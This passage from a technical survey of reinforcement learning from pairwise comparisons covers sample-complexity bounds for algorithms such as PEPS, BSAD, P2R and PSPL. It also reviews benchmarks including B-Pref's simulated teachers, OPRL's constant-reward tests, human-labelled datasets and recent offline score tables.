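| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³SA/ε² = 500,000 |
| PEPS, stopping at a set accuracy | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε = 500 million |
| PEPS, using all its episodes | HS²A/ε² = 400,000 | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε = 402 million |
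| Lower bound for any algorithm | SA/ε² = 4,000 | HSA/ε² = 20,000 |

A lower bound is a number that no algorithm can go below for some environments and teachers. The factor SA appears because each state can contain its own dueling bandit, and solving one gives no information about the others. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses this idea in a proof for comparisons of actions within a state. It constructs problems that differ only in the teacher's preferences at one state, shows the minimum loss the learner must incur there, and adds up these losses over all states.

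The best upper bound on the number of comparisons is 25 times the lower bound in this example, and H² times in general. These results don't show whether a better algorithm could close the gap or whether the lower bound is too low. The factor H² arises because PPS and PEPS guard against the worst case, in which the errors at all H steps add up.

These are large numbers for a problem with only 40 combinations of state and action. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, 100,000 answers would take between 80 and 140 hours. But the bounds cover the least favourable environment and teacher that the assumptions allow, so they are more useful for showing how the number of comparisons grows than for planning a real study. Halving ε quadruples that number, whereas doubling the number of states only doubles it, at least for PPS and the first version of PEPS.

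The choice between the two versions of PEPS depends on ε. In the example, the second version needs four times as many comparisons and saves only a fifth of the steps, because most of the steps in both versions, 400 million, are spent learning to reach each state (the term S⁴AH³/ε). If ε is 0.01, the first version needs about 104 billion steps and the second about 4 billion, while the second still needs four times as many comparisons. The second version becomes attractive only when ε is well below 1/S, which is 0.05 here.

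Even these figures are too favorable to PEPS because they omit the cube of a logarithm in the shared term. Including it would multiply that term by more than 1,000 in this example if the guarantee is to hold with 95% probability. Part of the bound's size probably comes from rewarding only one target state at a time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an exploration algorithm that does the same and attributes its loose dependence on episode length to this design. Later exploration methods have tighter bounds, but they require numerical rewards after exploration, so their results do not carry over directly to PEPS.

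### Experiments with a few dozen episodes

Xu and colleagues compared PEPS with DPS and EPMC in two kinds of small environment. In the first, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Three randomly placed squares each have a reward of 1/3, and the best possible return is 2/3. The second consists of randomly generated environments with 20 states and five steps, where actions have random outcomes. A simulated teacher answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, making almost no errors in one condition and many in another.

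Each algorithm had a budget of two to eight episodes per non-terminal state. In the grid, this meant 30 to 120 episodes, or at most 60 comparisons. Averaged over 32 runs, PEPS found better policies than the other two methods in both environments. With nearly error-free answers, it almost always found the best route through the grid. In the random environments, its lead was larger than two standard deviations. EPMC hardly improved as the budget increased.

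Xu and colleagues think DPS and EPMC need good estimates of action values to explore efficiently, and that a few dozen episodes are too few to get them. PEPS forces the agent to compare actions in every state it can easily reach. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

The comparison also favoured PEPS in some respects. DPS and EPMC were designed to lose little return while learning, but the experiment measured only the final policy. The researchers tuned PEPS but used default settings for the other two methods. They also modified PEPS, replacing EULER with ordinary Q-learning and collecting comparisons from whatever state the agent reached. The theorems do not cover this version, and its budget was thousands of times smaller than the bounds require.

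Another test used a teacher whose probability of choosing correctly rose by only one percentage point for each unit of difference in return. In the grid, where returns differ by at most 2/3, this teacher was right at most 50.7% of the time. PEPS did no better than the other methods in the grid, which is unsurprising with so few answers. It still did better in the random environments, where returns differ more.

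PEPS again outperformed both methods in another test, which used error-free answers. The assumption about the teacher holds in the grid, because each move always has the same outcome, but it is not guaranteed to hold in the random environments. The success of PEPS there suggests that cases in which the better policy usually loses may be uncommon in such environments, though two environments are too few to tell.

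### Comparing batches instead of single trajectories

Another way to keep luck from hiding a policy's value is to have the teacher compare two batches of trajectories and choose the one with the higher average return, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024). In the paper's example, one action returns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while another always returns exactly 1. The first action is nearly twice as valuable on average but wins only 10% of single comparisons.

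The first action wins a comparison of small batches if its batch contains at least one return of 10. This happens 34% of the time with four trajectories per batch and 52% with seven, so the better action usually wins when batches contain seven or more. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the batch size is at least proportional to D²/Δ², where D is the highest possible return and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and another. Ignoring constants, this gives a batch size of about 120 in the example, so the condition can require much larger batches than necessary.

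Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), works backwards through the steps like PPS and PEPS. But it explores all the states at a given step together, instead of rewarding one target at a time, and moves on as soon as it has identified the best action in each. With M trajectories per batch, it finds the exact best policy after about

H³MSA³ / (g p)²

episodes, where g is the smallest margin over one half by which a best action wins, and p is the probability of reaching the hardest state under the policy most likely to reach it.

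This bound is lower when actions differ clearly, because g is then larger. It grows only in proportion to the number of states if g and p stay the same. PEPS has the advantage when some states are very hard to reach. If p is 0.01, BSAD's bound increases by a factor of 10,000, whereas PEPS can ignore such a state if it falls below the threshold.

Zhang's group tested BSAD on a slightly extended version of their example. With batches of two or four, it settled on the wrong action, as calculated above. With larger batches it found the right one, although very large batches wasted episodes. It also learned faster than a batched form of PEPS. However, the problem was tiny and the answers were error-free. In practice, with seven trajectories per batch, a person would have to watch 14 trajectories and estimate two averages to give each answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this should not be much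 harder than comparing single trajectories if batches are moderately small, but their experiment had no human participants.

### Other tabular results since 2020

Bounds that grow only linearly with the number of states also exist without batches. One example in Zhang's comparison of methods is P2R, which turns comparisons into approximate rewards and passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm. Combined with Q-learning, P2R needs about H⁴SA/ε² episodes. The PEPS bounds on steps contain the factors S² and S⁴. The exact figures are not directly comparable, because the P2R bound counts episodes and allows returns as high as H, while the PEPS bounds count steps and limit returns to 1.

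Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, returned to the approach of DPS but aimed for a good final policy instead of low regret during learning. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), first narrows its distributions with stored comparisons and then draws two guesses per round, as DPS does. Unlike the guarantee for DPS, theirs covers a finite number of episodes. Without constants and logarithms, the expected loss of the final policy after K new comparisons is at most about

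√((qS²AH³ + SAH²ε²) / K),

where q is the probability that the stored comparisons alone would fail to give an ε-optimal policy. For 20 states, two actions, five steps and ε at 0.1, the first term is 100,000 if q is close to 1, and the second is only 10. If better stored data reduce q to 0.1, about a tenth as many new comparisons are enough for the same bound. The guarantee is Bayesian, however. It averages over the environments and rewards that the learner considered possible at the outset, so it says less about the worst case than the bounds for PEPS do.

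Xu and colleagues left open whether regret could have a finite-time bound, and what happens if the assumption about the teacher is only approximately true. Later work answered the first question mainly for trajectories described by a list of features. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies a case related to the second, in which several sources compare each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. The sources' answers may deviate from the assumed model as long as the total deviation stays within a budget. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on regret that grow in the same way with the number of episodes and the size of this budget.

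## Do comparisons cost more data than numerical rewards?

Reinforcement learning takes many steps even with numerical rewards, so the large bounds for algorithms such as PEPS don't show how much extra data comparisons require. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin prove that a standard algorithm can learn from comparisons in as many steps as it would need with rewards, although the teacher may have to give a very large number of answers.

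### Turning answers into rewards

Their method, P2R (preference-to-reward), sits between the teacher and a standard algorithm. It records one reference trajectory τ₀ and keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R follows these steps.

1. It computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every reward function r on the list.
2. If the results nearly agree, it passes one of them to the algorithm without asking the teacher.
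3. If they disagree, it asks the teacher to compare τ with τ₀ many times, and converts the share of answers that favour τ into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 73% means a difference of 1.
4. It removes the reward functions that fit this difference poorly.

P2R can treat a single action in a single state the same way, which suits algorithms that need a reward after every action. The teacher then compares actions by their immediate reward.

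The number of questions depends on how often the reward functions on the list can still disagree. With S states and A actions, this happens about SA times, because each state-action pair has its own unknown reward. After that, the algorithm can run for millions of steps without another question. Asking about every step would make the teacher's work grow with the length of training. Learning the whole reward function in advance would require the agent to explore everywhere, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

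In the tabular setting, P2R combined with an algorithm called UCBVI-BF finds an ε-optimal policy after about H³SA/ε² episodes of H steps each, the same as with numerical rewards. The teacher gives about

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

answers, again without constants and logarithms. If the environment is complicated and the reward simple, the algorithm may need many more steps without needing more answers.

The factor α is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point, which depends on how far apart two rewards can be.

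| Largest difference | Chance of preferring the better option | Slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

When the teacher almost always picks the same option, it takes a huge number of answers to tell a large difference from a slightly larger one. For 20 states, two actions and five steps, with step rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.5 (a tenth of the highest possible return), the bounds come to 20,000 episodes and about 4 million answers, even though the teacher compares only single moves. A method that needs no extra steps can therefore still require more answers than a person could give.

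The guarantee also requires that the true reward function be on the initial list and that the algorithm tolerate small errors in its rewards. Tabular algorithms tolerate errors up to about ε/H. P2R must also be given the curve that links differences in reward to the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher prefers winning a gamble to a safe result 73% of the time, and the safe result to losing 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning is worth 1 more than the safe result and losing is worth 2 less, so a gamble with a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.2 less than the safe result. If 88% corresponds to a difference of only 1.2 on the teacher's actual curve, the same gamble is worth 0.12 more than the safe result. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two candidate curves.

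Another weakness is that P2R treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent, when a person who remembers their first answer would probably repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a variant in which the teacher ranks many copies of the same trajectories at once.

### Describing trajectories by a few features

A short list of features can reduce what the learner must learn about the reward. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes each trajectory by d numbers and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them. In the room, two features are enough, the number of moves and the number of fast moves. The crossing "fast, fast" has the features 2 and 2, so with weights of −1 and −c its score is −2 − 2c, which equals its return. Features can also describe a trajectory as a whole, such as whether the robot ever jolted twice in a row.

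The learner knows the features and estimates the weights. In each round, it keeps every policy that could still be the best, given its uncertainty about the weights. From these it chooses the two whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons have left uncertain. It follows each policy for one episode, and the teacher compares the two trajectories. The result holds after any finite number of rounds, unlike the guarantee for DPS.

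If the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions, its regret after T rounds grows like

(W√(κB) + WB) d √T,

apart from logarithms. W and B limit the size of the weights and features, and so limit how far apart two scores can be. The factor κ is 1/α, so it is large when the teacher's answers are nearly certain. The number of states doesn't appear. Doubling the number of features doubles the regret, so the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same average loss. There is little room for improvement in d and T, because the lower bound for a related one-state problem also grows like d√T.

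If the learner doesn't know the environment, the bound becomes

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

The first term bounds the loss from learning what the teacher wants, and the other two bound the loss from learning where actions lead. With 20 states, two actions, five steps, two features and scores that differ by at most 1, κ is about 5. The first term is then 10√T, while the other two add up to 671√T. Almost all of the bound therefore comes from learning the environment, though upper bounds only suggest where the actual loss comes from. Since a round can lose at most 1, the bound is also too loose to be useful until after about 460,000 rounds.

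### Beyond tables and short lists

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to list. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, therefore allow any class of functions of limited complexity for the environment, and another for the preferences. One of their measures of complexity is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which each can still surprise a learner who has seen the earlier ones. For a preference model with d features, it is about d. The regret still grows like the square root of the number of episodes, but it depends on the complexity of the two classes instead of the number of states. When both classes are linear in known features, the bound is within a factor of √H of the lower bound, ignoring logarithms.

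Their regret adds up how far the best policy's win rate against the chosen policies exceeds 50%, so it measures lost comparisons rather than lost return. Defining it requires no reward function, only a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that the von Neumann winner always meets this condition.

The main drawback is computing time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, and Wang's group add that this is true even in the tabular setting. For preferences that concern only the final state, Wang's group offer a practical alternative. Two copies of a learner play against each other, and the teacher's answer decides which copy earns a reward of 1. This method finds an approximate von Neumann winner after about S²AH³/ε² episodes and the same number of teacher answers.

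### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

A learner that can request new comparisons benefits from trying options it is uncertain about, but doing so is harmful when the dataset is fixed. Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of comparisons among three routes and only one comparison with a fourth, which the fourth route won. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the cross-entropy loss, gives the fourth route a very high score because the data contain no losses for it. A policy that maximises the score then takes that route.

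*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that maximum likelihood can fail however large the dataset is. In a one-state problem with four actions, the resulting policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons greater than one. With a pessimistic version of the method, the loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

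The pessimistic learner scores each policy by the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the answers reasonably well. If it estimates the value of one route at 3 ± 0.2 and another at 5 ± 4, it compares 2.8 with 1 and chooses the first route.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to general classes of reward functions. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the method scores each policy by its advantage over a reference, and the paper recommends using the stored behaviour as that reference. The stored behaviour has zero advantage over itself under every reward function, so the policy with the highest worst-case advantage should do at least as well.

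The learned policy can also compete with any target policy that the data cover. With N comparisons, it falls short of the target by at most about

Cκ √(log M / N),

where M measures the size of the class of reward functions. C measures coverage, or more precisely how wrong a reward function could be about the target policy while still fitting the stored comparisons. The data don't have to cover bad policies. But if no stored comparison bears on what the target policy does, C can be infinite and the guarantee is empty.

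Comparisons may not be enough to find a good policy, even when the data covers each of its moves separately. Suppose a robot pours two glasses, each either quickly or slowly, and the data contains only the trajectories "quick, slow" and "slow, quick", so both speeds are well covered for each glass. If the owner finds the two trajectories equally good, they may want both glasses poured quickly or both poured slowly, and no number of comparisons between these trajectories can determine which. A numerical reward for each pour would distinguish the two cases.

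Zhan and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in general, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. Covering whole trajectories can be exponentially harder than covering individual moves. If a good policy makes ten moves, and each appears in half of the stored trajectories independently of the others, all ten appear together in only about one trajectory in 1,024. This is the worst case, and much less coverage can be enough when the class of reward functions is simple.

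Comparing actions avoids the problem because the data then only needs to cover single actions. But the result assumes that the teacher can foresee each action's long-term value and that the best action is rarely nearly tied with another.

Exact pessimism is also hard to compute. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on reward functions with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues list several practical approximations for neural networks, including implicit Q-learning, the algorithm used in P-IQL. They also see a form of pessimism in the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training.

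### Judging only the outcome

The difficulty in the pouring example arises because the owner judges whole trajectories, and numerical scores for whole trajectories would have the same weakness. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that explores but receives only one number, at the end of each episode, and then replace that number with a Bradley-Terry comparison of two episodes.

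Their bound depends on coverability, which describes how well the best imaginable dataset could cover all policies at once. In the tabular setting it is at most SA, because a dataset with equal shares of every state and action covers any policy to that degree. With returns between 0 and 1, the learner finds an ε-optimal policy after about

C_cov d H³ / ε²

episodes, where C_cov is the coverability and d is the complexity of the function classes. This is about H times the bound for a similar algorithm that receives a reward after every step. Using comparisons instead of outcome scores leaves the bound unchanged, apart from logarithms and a constant that depends on how consistently the teacher follows the reward.

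The algorithm chooses its reward model and value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. Most practical methods fit the reward model first. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this can leave the learner stuck with exploration that produces no informative data, and that in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Similarly, the robot that never tries a fast move from square 0 never learns that its owner would like it.

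The paper also describes two-step problems in which about d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner gets a reward after each step, but the number grows exponentially with d if it sees only the outcome, even when it knows exactly where every action leads. This doesn't contradict the first bound, which depends on coverability rather than on the reward function having a simple form. The lower bound concerns numerical outcomes, but there is little reason to expect comparisons to do better, because they carry less information.

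### Adding new comparisons to old ones

A learner with an imperfect set of stored comparisons can fill the gaps by collecting new ones. PSPL, which Agnihotri and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, does this by using the stored comparisons to decide what to explore.

In the 20-state example with ε at 0.1, PSPL's bound guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.1 after about 10 million new comparisons if q, the chance that the stored comparisons alone are not enough, is close to 1. The number falls to about 100,000 if q is 0.01, and to about 2,000 if q is 0.0001. The bound remains finite even when the stored data are poor, whereas a purely offline method can then have no guarantee.

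### One rule behind every answer

All these results assume that one fixed rule generates the answers. In P2R, the rule is a known function of the difference in reward. In *Dueling RL*, it is the same kind of function applied to a weighted sum of features. Chen, Zhong and colleagues allow a much wider range of rules, but the rule must still stay the same in every episode. Only separate work on regret under drifting preferences relaxes this assumption.

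P2R saves questions because of this assumption. It never restores a reward function to the list after removing it. Suppose it has learned that the robot's owner has c near 0.5, and c then rises to 2 because the robot starts carrying glasses. P2R has already removed the reward functions with c near 2. The remaining ones agree about the fast crossing, so P2R keeps supplying the old reward and doesn't ask the owner again.

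Pessimism guards against scarce data, so it doesn't solve the problem of outdated data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner prefers the fast crossing to four gentle moves 73% of the time before the change and 12% of the time after it. In a dataset of 900 old answers and 100 new ones, about 67% favour the fast crossing, which implies that it is better by 0.7. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is only about 0.13, so even a pessimistic learner chooses the fast crossing, although it is now worse by 2.

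## What do the benchmarks measure, and what have they shown?

The theory of learning from comparisons assumes a teacher who follows one fixed rule, and most experiments simulate such a teacher. A simulated teacher can answer thousands of questions in seconds, and researchers can then use its reward function to score the trained agent. But such a benchmark only measures how well an agent recovers a reward that someone has already written.

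### B-Pref and its six teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, proposed a common test for complex robot control, which the field had lacked. It has four simulated tasks. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The agent observes its state directly instead of through a camera, and the true reward gives credit for partial progress. For the walking tasks, the score is

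normalised return = (average return after learning from comparisons) / (average return after learning from the true reward).

Normalised return is a method's return divided by the return from training on the true reward. When Hu's group compared QPA with PEBBLE, PEBBLE reached 389 on two-legged walking with 100 answers to pairwise comparisons, and training on the true reward reached 949, so PEBBLE's normalised return was 0.41. For the robot arm, the score is the share of successful attempts.

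The number of answers is fixed in advance, at 500 to 2,000 for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm. A person working at the pace of Christiano's contractors would need 17 to 28 hours to give 20,000 answers.

Earlier experiments mostly used error-free teachers. B-Pref adds five teachers, each with one quirk. The last column shows how each responds to two clips with returns of 10 and 9.

| Teacher | Rule | Response to returns of 10 and 9 |
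|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher return | Always picks the first |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1 | Picks the first 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Picks the higher return, then reverses 10% of its answers | Picks the first 90% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both returns are below a threshold | Picks the first, if the threshold is 2 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold | Declares a tie, if the threshold is 2 |
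| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight | Depends on when the rewards occurred |

The Stochastic and Mistake teachers err on different comparisons. When two clips have returns of 20 and 10, the Stochastic teacher almost never picks the worse one, but the Mistake teacher still does so 10% of the time.

The threshold for the Skip and Equal teachers is 10% of the reward the agent currently averages over a clip. An agent that averages a total reward of 400 in a 1,000-step episode averages 20 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2. If the agent improves to 800 per episode, the threshold rises to 4.

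The Myopic teacher multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by 0.9^(H − t). Suppose one clip has rewards of 5, 0 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 4.5. The first has the higher sum, but the teacher prefers the second because its weighted total is 4.5, compared with 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 for the first. The teacher discounts earlier steps rather than later ones, like a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

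Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single quirk may not describe a real person, although researchers can combine them. All six teachers also judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. B-Pref therefore cannot test how well a method learns from people who consider what would happen after the clip, as the participants in Knox's delivery game seemed to do.

### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE, which reuses old experience, with PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method that learns only from recent experience. They ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the effect of unusually good or bad runs. PEBBLE did better in most settings, with especially large leads on the robot-arm tasks.

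Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On four-legged walking, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. One plausible reason is that the Oracle has to choose between two clips even when they are nearly identical, so the reward model learns to treat a trivial difference as important.

*B-Pref* presents these scores as charts, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives numbers for PEBBLE on two robot-arm tasks. The table shows the final return when a given share of answers is wrong and errors are equally likely on every pair.

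| Wrong answers | Sweeping | Hammering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 2,478 |
| 20% | 217 | 1,608 |
| 30% | 115 | 437 |
| 40% | 37 | 468 |

The runs varied widely: for sweeping with 10% wrong answers, the standard deviation was 934, larger than the average. Still, returns fall steeply on both tasks well before the answers become useless, since most are right even at a 40% error rate. Errors that depend on what the clips contain can do less harm. With one such type, PEBBLE's return on sweeping at a 40% error rate was 302, compared with 37 for random errors.

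Newer methods may be less fragile. When Yang and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the answers in their four-legged tasks, FB-PbRL's performance fell only gradually. Softening the labels does not reliably protect against wrong answers. STAR reduced overfitting with softened labels, but its teacher made no errors. When Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE on labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, with the Mistake teacher and 500 questions about two-legged walking, the gain was marginal.

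B-Pref also compared ways of choosing which pairs of clips to ask about, using a four-legged walking task. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, or whose outcome the reward model predicted with little confidence, worked better than choosing at random. Choosing the most varied clips worked no better than random and took longer to compute. The uncertain pairs produced more ties from the Equal teacher but led to higher returns, so ties can apparently still help train the reward model. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

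Results from stored data are similarly mixed. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which introduced OPRL, selecting queries by ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five main tasks. On the fifth, which involves merging traffic, ensemble disagreement scored 89 and random selection scored 110. The paper's discussion reports a win on all five, which contradicts its table. Each score is an average of only three runs.

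### When the reward hardly matters

Offline benchmarks have a more basic problem. The OPRL paper, by Shin, Dragan and Brown, tested what happens when the learner gets no information about the reward. It used 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows some results for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression.

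| Task and stored data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Cheetah running, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze, many different goals | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random behaviour | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

The hopping robot did slightly better with a constant reward than with the true one. This is possible because the algorithm imitates stored actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If all rewards are zero, all actions get the same weight and the algorithm simply imitates the data. This works well if the stored behaviour is already good, but it fails in the maze, where the data contain trips to many different places and only the reward indicates which one matters.

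Shin and colleagues measured how much the true reward improves performance. They took the score of a policy trained with the true reward and divided its lead over the best uninformed alternative by its lead over the worst. The alternatives included a random policy. For the maze, this is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. Only five of the 17 datasets reached their 20% threshold, and they used those for their main experiments.

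Their figures also show how misleading the other 12 can be. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100, OPRL reached 94 on medium-quality hopping, but a constant reward scores 104, so this result isn't evidence that OPRL learned what the teacher wanted. The maze result is evidence, because OPRL scored 86 with 15 comparisons and a constant reward scores −16.

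A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is good, unless a constant reward scores much lower with the same data and algorithm. Low scores are more informative. On a hopping dataset where replacing the true reward with a constant did not lower the score in Shin's test, Kim and colleagues got a score of 12 with the standard reward model and 83 with the true reward. They used a different offline algorithm from Shin's, but the comparison suggests that the learned reward made the policy worse than a constant reward would have.

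Shin and colleagues designed tasks in which the same stored data have to serve different preferences, so that the reward matters. In one task, a cart with a pole attached moves along a track. The dataset contains 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each, and the table shows how many of those steps displayed the wanted behaviour.

| What the teacher prefers | Stored data | After learning |
|---|---|---|
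| Pole balanced upright | 23 | 111 |
| Pole spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Pole spinning counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

A constant reward cannot produce three different behaviours from the same data, so these gains must come from the comparisons.

Later researchers chose different datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LiRE, supplied new robot-arm and walking datasets because D4RL scores can be high even with wrong rewards. It noted that the datasets from Shin's group had been tested with 100 answers or fewer, and its own tests used 500, 1,000 or more. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses some of the LiRE data with only 100 or 200 answers, but adds an expert demonstration. Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main tests. Other researchers still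 report results on the D4RL walking and hopping tasks, as Luu and colleagues did in 2026.

### Labels from people

Kim and colleagues published the human answers that much of the later work relies on. They labelled the pairs themselves because they knew the tasks well and expected crowdsourced answers to be noisy.

| Tasks | Human answers per dataset |
|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 100 |
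| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 1,000 |
| Walking and hopping, without expert data | 500 |
| Walking and hopping, with expert data | 100 |
| Robot arm, demonstrations by one skilled operator | 100 |
| Robot arm, demonstrations by several operators | 500 |

People spent one to two hours labeling each walking and hopping dataset with expert data, or 36 to 72 seconds per answer. The datasets without expert data took at most ten minutes for 500 answers, or about a second per answer. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds. Answering in about a second suggests that people used quick rules of thumb rather than watching carefully, which fits the suspicion of Hejna's group that the labels behind CPL's worst result came from rules planned in advance.

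Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) focused on scale instead in *Uni-RLHF*. They objected that simulated teachers act like perfect experts who can give unlimited answers, while real projects increasingly depend on crowdsourced workers who can be confused, inconsistent or even malicious. Their datasets cover 30 tasks, including walking, mazes, a robot hand and driving, and contain about 15 million steps. That figure counts steps rather than answers, so it is not comparable with Kim's numbers. They used filters before and after labelling to remove unreliable answers, and report that agents trained on these labels performed competitively with agents trained on carefully designed rewards.

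The Uni-RLHF platform collects more than overall comparisons. Annotators can compare clips separately on speed, step size and posture. They can also rate a single clip as good, average or bad, mark important objects in an image, or pick out the decisive moments. Comparing attributes separately would help someone like the robot's owner, who wants both speed and gentleness, because a single overall answer mixes the two.

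Most studies that collect preferences from people still score the agent by the benchmark's own reward, which makes sense only if those people wanted what the reward measures. Kim and colleagues defend this by saying that their labellers were experts. In a separate test, members of the group watched pairs of maze runs without knowing which agent had produced them, with 40 trials for each comparison. They preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either older model. Although the judges were the researchers themselves, this test measures preference rather than benchmark reward.

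### Do simulated and human labels give the same result?

Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with those of an error-free simulated teacher and found that the two often disagreed on every task. The older reward models also handled the switch to human answers less well than Preference Transformer did, so a ranking of methods based on a simulated teacher may not hold when people give the answers.

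Luu and colleagues had the opposite problem on one hopping dataset, where simulated labels didn't work for the methods they compared, even in large numbers, so they switched to Kim's human labels. Yet their own reference model, which had simulated labels for thousands of additional pairs, scored 91 on the same dataset, so part of the problem may be how the methods use the labels.

A small study by Shin and colleagues found hardly any difference between human and simulated teachers. Six participants each answered 100 random questions about the medium-sized maze, and OPRL then chose the most informative answers from this pool. With these answers, OPRL scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. On the scale from 0 to 100, that is 87, compared with 86 for the simulated teacher. All six participants also taught the agent to circle an open area, a behaviour that the stored data never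 showed in full. In most cases, pooling everyone's answers worked better than using one participant's answers alone. But people can easily agree on a goal like reaching a particular spot, and pooling could do harm if the participants wanted different things.

### Current scores on the common tasks

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly recombine the older tasks and labels. Luu and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing nine methods with ten labelled pairs per task. Among the competitors left out of the discussion of VOTP above, FTB is the strongest on walking and hopping. It uses a generative model to produce improved versions of stored trajectories. The first four rows of the table give scores, and the last four give success rates in per cent.

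| Dataset | True reward | P-IQL | LiRE | FTB | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, without expert data (human labels) | 88 | 37 | 52 | 91 | 91 |
| Hopping, with expert data | 105 | 89 | 106 | 112 | 106 |
| Walking, without expert data | 73 | 32 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| Walking, with expert data | 110 | 103 | 110 | 77 | 108 |
| Opening a door | 79 | 37 | 84 | 43 | 84 |
| Opening a drawer | 83 | 36 | 70 | 53 | 71 |
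| Sliding a plate | 56 | 15 | 38 | 42 | 58 |
| Sweeping | 66 | 36 | 64 | 57 | 58 |

VOTP has the best average in both groups, but LiRE matches it or comes within two points on four of the eight datasets. LiRE does better on two more, the walking dataset without expert data and the sweeping dataset. VOTP's higher average for walking and hopping comes entirely from the one dataset with human labels, and most of its lead on the robot arm comes from the plate-sliding task. FTB needs about two days of training per run, compared with less than two hours for VOTP.

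Luu and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Ordinary P-IQL needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match training on the true reward in walking and hopping, but about 1,000 in the robot-arm tasks. Studies of walking and hopping have often used up to 500 labels, which is more than enough for the simplest method to do well and leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage.

The next table compares results on the same four walking and hopping datasets across three studies. "Ordinary reward model" refers to P-IQL.

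| Study | Labels per dataset | Ordinary reward model | Best method in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | 100 or 500, human | 62 | 84 (Preference Transformer) |
| Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | 100 or 500, the same human labels | 80 | 88 (Preference Transformer) |
| Luu and colleagues, 2026 | 10, mostly simulated | 65 | 93 (VOTP) |

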